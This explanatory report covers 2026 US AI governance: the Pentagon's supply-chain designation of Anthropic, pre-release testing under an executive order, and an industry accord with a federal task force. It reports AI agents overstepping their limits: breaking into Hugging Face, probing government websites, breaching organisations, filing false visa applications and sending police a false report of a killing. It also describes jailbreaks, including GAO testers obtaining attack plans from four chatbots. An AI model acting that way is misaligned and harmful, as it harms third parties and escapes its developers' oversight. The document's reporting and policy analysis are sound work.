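The difference in wording explains much of the disagreement about the designations. Lin reasoned that an adversary who subverts a system acts covertly, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how a product works, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the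 statute she applied and no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions.

The judges also focused on different kinds of restriction. Lin treated the usage policy as a promise that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The majority pointed to limits that Anthropic trains into Claude, which can make it refuse a task. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that such limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

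The findings on speech are harder to reconcile, but the courts were judging somewhat different acts. Lin reviewed the posts in which Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance". She also considered the ban and the boycott, which went well beyond military purchasing. The government conceded that no statute supported the boycott.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, arguing that Anthropic's conduct did not fit the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic also lost one claim in California, where it had cited the steel-seizure case to argue that the president had no constitutional authority at all to order agencies to stop using its products. Judge Lin found that the company had not shown this. She based her ruling on how and why the government excluded the company.

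Together the two rulings leave Claude barred from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Civilian agencies can buy it, and a defence contractor can use it for unrelated business.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's reading of "manipulate" could apply to any government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argued that the panel had departed from the court's precedents on fair procedure. Lin had relied on one of those precedents, an August ruling that the Pentagon should have let the Chinese company Hesai respond before listing it as a Chinese military company. The panel had considered any procedural failings harmless because a response from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

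Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among the supporters of the rehearing request, according to Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The administration opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Federal appeals courts normally grant a rehearing only after asking the other side for a response, so the filing leaves open the possibility of a rehearing but gives little indication of how likely one is.

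Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are too few to support a confident forecast. As of early December, no decision on the request for full-court review was known, and neither was any petition to the Supreme Court. Anthropic's time to petition the Supreme Court starts only after the D.C. Circuit has dealt with the request.

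### Whether the buyer should control the limits

One argument for the Pentagon's position is that software that refuses a lawful task during an operation could get people killed, and nobody can predict every refusal of a large language model. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made a similar argument the day after Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Another argument is that in a democracy, Congress and the courts are supposed to limit military surveillance, not a company's unelected executives.

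Anthropic can reply that its limits were narrow and that the Pentagon had known about them since it began using Claude. Manufacturers often warn that a product is unsuitable for some purpose, but a warning leaves the decision to the buyer, and Anthropic wanted a binding prohibition. Its argument about reliability also applies more to autonomous weapons than to surveillance, where the company was partly objecting to what the law allows. Someone who trusts Congress to update the law quickly will see less need for a supplier to impose its own limits.

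None of this settles whether the government had to go as far as it did. Lin and Anthropic both accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The designations went further by keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the department. That has a plausible purpose, because a contractor's software could bring the same refusals into a military system, although Michael's memo did not give this reason. The wider measures are much harder to justify on grounds of control and look like punishment, because a housing regulator's use of Claude has nothing to do with weapons, and neither does an aircraft maker's use of it in its accounts department.

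Even Lin's ruling gives safety limits little protection. It protects Anthropic's right to criticize the Pentagon but does not require the Pentagon to buy a model with such limits. A developer that refused the same uses without speaking publicly could lose its contract and have a weaker case than Anthropic's.

The punishment could still deter other companies from speaking. Technology trade groups told Lin that their members feared being treated the same way without warning. Thirty-eight people working in AI said the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

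### How much federal business is worth

Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. In February 2026 the company reported revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion, so the agreement represented at most:

$100 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 0.7 per cent

Even this overstates the money at stake, because $200 million was a ceiling. When the Pentagon signed a $200 million agreement with OpenAI in June 2025, it committed only about $2 million at the start. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered their products to civilian agencies for $1 for a year, presumably hoping for larger contracts later.

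A frontier developer could therefore give up its direct federal sales without much financial harm. The government's influence over the developer's other customers matters much more. The Pentagon spends more than $400 billion a year on contracts, and its contractors also buy AI. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the February and March measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

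Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says the designation has already cost it billions in lost business. Both figures are Anthropic's own estimates, and it had an interest in showing serious harm.

The dispute did not deter investors. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering so far, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its shares closed their first day 17 per cent above the offer price. This shows that the company could withstand the Pentagon's exclusion. It is weaker evidence that the company could have withstood the boycott, which Lin had blocked within a month.

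The day after the offering, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker quotes him complaining that the company's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions are broader than the two limits in the court record, and he may have been describing the stricter terms for commercial customers.

The government has also found it difficult to do without Anthropic. In April 2026, the company announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Within weeks, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

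## Government testing of models before release, 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, or flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. It could also work out how to exploit such flaws, which SiliconANGLE (2026) notes would save hackers much of the time they need to launch an attack. Anthropic gave selected partners early access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could start fixing their software before attackers had a similar tool.

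Trump administration officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order about testing models before release, fifteen months after the administration had repealed the only federal order that made developers report on dangerous models. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* attributes the change of mind to Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, so officials were not relying on one company's claims.

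CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give the government access to frontier models before release, according to SenX AI's *May 6 Roundup* (2026). Google's agreement covers its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

CAISI was small for this work. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the administration hired a CAISI director and fired him within days.

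### From the May draft to the June order

By May the White House had a draft order under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled. He said he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Reports at the time credited lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Tech Jacks Solutions, which traces this account to CBS News and Axios, marks it as unconfirmed, along with a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for a 14-day review. Both stories appear to rest on unnamed sources, whereas Trump gave his own explanation publicly.

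Accounts also differ on whether the cancelled order would have made review mandatory. Tech Jacks Solutions says it would have, but Tech Policy Press compared the May draft with the final order and found that both rule out mandatory licensing. Tom's Hardware mentions an early, unsigned draft that would have made the process mandatory, which may explain the confusion.

Some people who wanted more oversight were not sorry that the May draft failed. According to the blogger thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Dean Ball, who had worked on the administration's AI Action Plan, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the draft's review system was probably worse than nothing.

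Trump signed the order on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. The main known change was to shorten the review from 90 days to 30.

### What the order says

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model exceeds that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

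The order does not mention CAISI, although less than a year earlier the AI Action Plan had made it the lead agency for testing frontier models. The agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the threshold. But it also prevents companies from working out in advance whether their models are covered, which they could do with the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order.

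Developers of covered models can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners". Because the partners' early access comes after the government's review under the text, the public could wait considerably longer than a month. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release, which leaves out the partners' early access.

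The partners might be banks or power companies that use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Officials and the developer choose the partners together. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order gives no criteria for the choice.

The Treasury also had 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with developers and critical infrastructure operators, who take part voluntarily. If three companies' models found the same flaw in an operating system, the clearinghouse could confirm it once, decide how urgent it was and help distribute the patch. Without some coordination, powerful models could produce reports of flaws faster than software companies can check them.

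The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. This clause does not remove officials' powers under other laws.

### One model's path through the review

Suppose the company with the one-gigawatt data centre has nearly finished its model and wants to give it to trusted partners on 31 March 2027. The order limits the review to 30 days, and the other dates in this table are illustrative. The security arrangements come from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources because the White House has not published the detailed rules.

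| Date | What happens | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | The company asks whether the model is covered, and officials run the classified test | Yes, it does not have to ask |
| 22 February | The NSA's director decides that the model is covered | The order provides no appeal, but the decision does not oblige the company to do anything |
| 1 March | Officials get a nearly final version, kept in a high-security environment with a log of who uses it | Yes, and it can negotiate terms first |
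| 1 to 30 March | Officials test the model and may ask for changes | Yes |
| 15 March | The company and officials choose trusted partners | Yes, it can reject a name or leave the process |
| 31 March | The partners get the model | The company can go ahead even if officials object |
| 30 April | The company releases the model to the public | The company chooses the date |

Axios reports that the framework applies only to closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service or its partners. It would not cover a model whose weights the company planned to publish.

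A developer might take part even if it disliked the terms. Mondaq warns that refusing could bring national-security scrutiny and damage a developer's reputation. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* says participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. Events in June gave developers another reason to cooperate.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

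At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Lutnick demanded the company cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it couldn't check everyone's nationality.

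According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was worried about a jailbreak that could get around Fable 5's safeguards against finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The letter relied on export controls, which can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls this way.

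On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added new safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the letter. This is the clearest known case in 2026 of the executive interrupting a frontier model's release and getting its developer to change it, and officials did so without using the new order.

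The Trump administration treated OpenAI more gently. Two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios relied on one unnamed source, but OpenAI then released the model in stages and said it did not prefer to launch models this way. The government approved access customer by customer during the preview, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

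OpenAI began the preview on 26 June and released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. It is unclear how much of that 13-day gap was due to the government. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had already spent 700,000 GPU hours attacking its own safeguards, equivalent to running 10,000 chips for about three days, and planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch.

The talks may still have changed the model or its safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Outsiders can't check which changes the government asked for. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light", because the company didn't need one. The official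 described the law fairly, but the denial is odd given that the government had been approving customers for the launch.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the voluntary framework, which sets out how the review works. A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. It is unclear whether the Treasury met its 2 July deadline for the clearinghouse.

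The White House then decided not to publish the framework. Officials presented it to selected companies in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they are largely relying on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

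Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted its new model, Astra, and called the process "productive". There is no public evidence that the review delayed or changed Astra. CBS News notes that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results, or even say that a review took place, so other developers may have submitted models without the public knowing.

CAISI might have filled some of this gap, but it had stopped publishing its evaluations by August, when members of Congress began asking why. The director who took over in April had resigned after a few months. By November the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still had no permanent head.

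Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass a company or the president. Others think closer ties to Trump could bring the office more money and attention. If CAISI published its methods and results, outsiders could at least look for signs of political interference.

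### Whether testing should be compulsory

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. One argument for compulsory tests is that, under a voluntary system, a developer that waits a month for officials to review its model can lose customers to a competitor that skips the review. A general testing requirement would need a statute.

Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has proposed relying less on government testers. The government would accredit private organisations, which would work inside frontier developers and call in regulators when a company falls short. She argues that the government cannot verify every model itself, which seems realistic given CAISI's budget.

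Trump objected that review slows American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so a 30-day review would equal about a seventh of that lead, and a 90-day review more than two-fifths. The technical lead would shrink by less than these fractions, because a developer can keep training its next model while officials test the last one. The main cost of a 30-day review is a month of lost sales, which a developer can reduce by letting officials test alongside its own staff.

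Chinese developers would not face the same delay. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two advanced Chinese models in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

Another objection is that review favours large companies. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the rules. According to Semafor, people in the industry worry that companies not briefed won't volunteer for a process they know little about.

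A small developer is unlikely to have a covered model, so it would usually not be reviewed. But it can't plan for rules it hasn't seen, while its largest competitors helped edit them. Publishing the framework would remove much of this disadvantage without revealing the classified test. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked for the framework to be published.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe and that the review's real value is to give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence. That is a good reason to keep test results private, but a weaker one for hiding who qualifies as a trusted partner. A head start for the NSA also does not necessarily protect the public.

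Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's policy. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute feared that officials could use their choice of trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration, a credible fear given that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic.

Thierer and Londoño are usually sceptical of regulation, but their complaints also support the case for a carefully written statute. By its terms, the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Congress could set criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, so a company might have more protection under a mandatory system than under this voluntary one. Software companies seem to prefer the voluntary approach for now, and the Business Software Alliance, which represents them, welcomed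 the order.

### What a cyber threshold leaves out

The order's definition covers a model that could help someone make a biological weapon only if the model is also unusually good at hacking. Under Biden's 2023 order, the government asked companies about biological weapons and self-replication as well as cyberattacks. General improvements often make a model better at many things, so the NSA's test may still identify some models that are dangerous in other ways. Officials would then have access to those models, but the order does not require tests for any other danger.

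The framework may be broader in practice because, Axios reports, it refers to state-of-the-art capabilities and "national security risks" without clearly defining either. Officials could read these terms to include biology, and developers would have to guess what is covered.

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office secretly tested whether Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok would help plan physical attacks. Investigators asked two of them about a mass-casualty bombing and two about an attack on the electrical grid. All four products refused some requests, removed information or suspended the account. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators got around these safeguards and obtained usable information from each product in less than 12 hours. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans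 in test* adds that experts confirmed the suggested explosives would detonate.

The tests show that safeguards can fail on dangers a hacking benchmark would not measure. However, the investigators ran too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the products. They also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so the tests don't show how much the models would add to what a determined attacker could find elsewhere. The products were already on sale, whereas the June order covers only unreleased models.

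Leaving out open models creates another gap. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change it or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once someone has downloaded an open model's weights, the developer can't take them back, so testing before release matters more for open models.

The review may also come too late for some dangers. The White House encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, by which time employees may have been using them for months. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic later admitted to three similar incidents. Axios says the Hugging Face breach shows a gap in the framework, because a model can cause harm before its developer releases it.

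## The September 2026 accord and the federal task force

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several cases in 2026 in which an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) gained access to systems its developer had not meant it to access. Most happened while companies were testing or training models, a stage that the voluntary review under the June order does not cover.

| What happened | When | When it came out |
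|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during security tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites | Summer | OpenAI disclosed it by 25 September |
| An Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department | May to August | Anthropic found it in late September and disclosed it in October |

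Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, and that the State Department processed none of them. For the other cases, the table shows when the public could have known, though officials may have heard earlier. The Polish station RMF24 reports in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* that Anthropic also found that a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing.

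None of the disclosed incidents caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, as the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes. But developers often disclosed an incident weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had found it, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. An agency that hears about an incident four months late can't warn other likely targets, and the logs it needs to investigate may be gone.

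### The order that renamed AI

On 29 September Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House. The same day he released an executive order and an accord with six companies.

The order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites and reports. Existing regulations and contracts keep the old terms. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the full text, the new name is meant to improve the technology's reputation. The newspaper cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI.

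For now, "super intelligence" means the same as "AI" because the order adopts the existing statutory definition of AI. A program that predicts which tax returns contain errors therefore officially counts as super intelligence. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to send him a proposed new definition for Congress to enact. A new definition could have more practical effect than the renaming because it could change which systems existing AI statutes cover. The order puts no duties on developers.

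### The four commitments

The other document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 voluntary commitments, are not on the list.

Under the accord, each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits". The table follows the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

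| Commitment | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models in training and in use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from getting into outside systems in unintended ways | The company's internal team, then its outside auditor | The internal team must make sure the company fixes the problem |
| An internal team that makes sure the controls work | The board committee, which receives its reports | The committee must make sure the company fixes the problem |
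| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | The board committee, which receives its reports | No stated consequence |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees all of this | Nobody outside the company | No stated consequence |

The government does not appoint the auditor, and the accord sets no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies promised to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. Until they do, one auditor might spend months attacking a company's safeguards while another reads a different company's policy documents, and both companies could claim to have kept their promise of an audit.

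The design closely resembles American rules on company accounts. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to maintain internal financial controls and have an independent audit committee on the board, and larger ones must have an outside auditor examine the controls. Financial auditors also work to published standards, and a public board inspects them. A chief executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord includes similar measures for companies but no inspectors or penalties.

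The visa applications show what the accord might add. If the accord had been in force in May, Anthropic's controls should have caught a test model using a live government website. If they missed it, the internal team might have found the gap by checking the logs, and an auditor might have asked how the company kept its tests away from real websites. Any of these checks could have uncovered the problem before late September. But none of the accord's four commitments would have required Anthropic to tell the State Department.

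Trump called the accord "morally binding", which has no legal meaning. A company that broke it could still face some legal risk. The FTC could treat a broken promise as deception, as with the 2023 commitments, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important to its value. Both routes depend on someone discovering the breach, and the accord does not require companies to publish their audit reports.

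### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, chairs it. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

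The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

The initial plans for the task force left out CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, treated the omission as a weakness. It is surprising because Trump created the task force after a series of AI break-ins. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, later got a role, which partly fills the gap.

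The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, that gave it 120 days to report to Trump, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. Under the reported charter, the report will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The task force will also study how well existing channels for reporting AI incidents work, and whether the law should require AI companies to use them.

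At the same meeting the task force agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers. It will cover:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and other "dual-use" applications, which can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes;
- "model control and accountability".

Including biosecurity matters because the June order selects models for review only by their cyber capabilities. A study could give the administration a reason to select them by biosecurity risk too, but it does not itself change the order.

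Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord, and Michael is designing the system companies will use to report incidents. Michael wrote the memo behind Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts and was still calling the company a supply-chain risk on 20 November, so Anthropic may hesitate to give him a full account of its mistakes.

The task force has no statutory power to fine companies or make rules for them, but its members have powers in their own agencies. Ferguson's FTC can investigate and sue companies, and Hegseth's department decides which ones it buys from.

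### Whether reporting incidents became compulsory

In early October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force's leaders said in a statement that notifying the government and repairing the harm were not optional, and that delays and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". RMF24 noted that the statement did not specify any penalty.

The administration's later actions show that reporting had not become a legal duty. Participants in the 15 October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported and Stan cites. The next day CISA, the National Security Agency and the standards agency NIST published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. On 17 October, according to MeriTalk, Clayton cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. He would not have needed to do so if the October statement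 had already made reporting mandatory.

A public statement from officials cannot impose a duty on private companies unless a statute supports it. Biden's administration had used the Defense Production Act to demand reports from AI developers, but there is no sign that Trump's did the same in October. Trump's administration could still put pressure on companies, which have good reason to cooperate if they want federal contracts or export licences. Clayton said that he had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and prevent a repeat, and that a company is responsible if its product hacks someone's website.

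State law was already stricter in some respects. California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. But its definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Twenty incomplete visa forms and many of the summer's other incidents probably wouldn't qualify. A federal rule aimed at them would have to cover much less serious events.

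On 4 November Michael promised to publish, within a week or two, all the laws and regulations that already apply to American AI companies. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* quotes him as saying that the aim was to make Americans confident that the companies would "do the right thing". The list could clarify companies' existing duties but would not add to them.

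### The November proposal on liability

The task force met on 12 November and discussed reducing the legal risk of making reports, as a way to encourage them. News accounts differ on who would benefit.

| Account | Who would get relief |
|---|---|
| Reuters, carried by CNA | Critical infrastructure providers that report attacks and security flaws |
| Bloomberg, carried by Shorouk News | AI companies that report serious security incidents |
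| Geller, quoting the task force | Companies whose defences an AI-driven attack overwhelmed |
| LeMagIT | AI companies whose models carry out attacks |

Liability relief for a hospital that an AI agent has attacked is very different from relief for the agent's developer. The best evidence of which one the task force meant is Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, which quotes the task force directly. The task force refers to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which describes victims. *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, therefore probably misreads the proposal.

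Bloomberg's account, which came from an unnamed official, may be partly compatible with Geller's, since an AI company can also be the victim of an attack, as Hugging Face was. Citing Bloomberg, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News reports in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months, with a possible extension. Officials thought the standards agencies use to punish companies after a cyberattack might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information.

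Suppose an AI agent breaks into a bank whose security would have been adequate in 2025. On Geller's reading, the task force wants the bank's regulator to refrain from penalising the bank. The bank's customers could still sue, because a regulator's decision not to act does not bind private plaintiffs. The agent's developer would get no protection. The regulator could ignore the advice, since the task force can't order it to change its enforcement policy.

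There is a sensible case for this kind of relief. American aviation regulators have long waived penalties for many accidental violations that pilots report promptly, because they value the information more than the fine. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and relief for AI incidents would need similar exceptions. Otherwise, a company could neglect its security and avoid the consequences by filing a report.

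The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that monitor their networks for attacks and share what they find, was also due to expire in December 2026, CNA reported. Without the act, some of that monitoring and sharing might break wiretapping laws. Only Congress can extend it, so companies could lose this more secure statutory protection even if the administration offered them a year of leniency from regulators.

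### The dates set on 3 December

On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it owns. They agreed on the first dates for carrying out the accord, according to the White House statement as reported by Reuters in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
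| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make compliance with the accord easier to check. By New Year's Day, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have missed a deadline it agreed to. Large developers already have safety teams, so the first item may require little more than giving an existing team a new task.

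The dates cover setting up the audit system but not its findings, and there is no date for the first completed audit. The companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Those standards are internal to each company, so there may be six versions of them. The promise about the board committee is the weakest because a company only has to aim for the date, and can miss it without breaking the promise.

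At the meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. The day before, the government had urged important industries to upgrade their systems, and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had joined a statement supporting a quicker move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, according to The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft joined the statement although they had not signed the accord in September. Clayton has suggested that more companies could join the accord later.

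### The dialogue with China

An agent that escapes its developer's control could also reach systems in another country. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", though Reuters reported that the government said it valued the US use of the new term. The next exchange was due by November, and it is unclear whether it took place.

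An incident channel could be useful even if the two governments agree on little else. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack by the US government. American officials could quickly call to explain the accident and help stop the damage. But they can only explain an incident they know about, and in 2026 they often depended on developers to tell them. The dialogue therefore needs the reporting system that Michael is still designing.

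China's developers have the same problem in reverse, and the accord doesn't cover them. The American chip rule of 19 November may also make the talks harder, because China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures against it.

### Pressure or statute

The administration argues that the accord can get commitments quickly without writing the details into law. At the signing, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Clayton wants candid talks that keep the government informed without holding developers back. He has pointed to how American financial regulators supervise risk management, although they have legal powers that his task force lacks.

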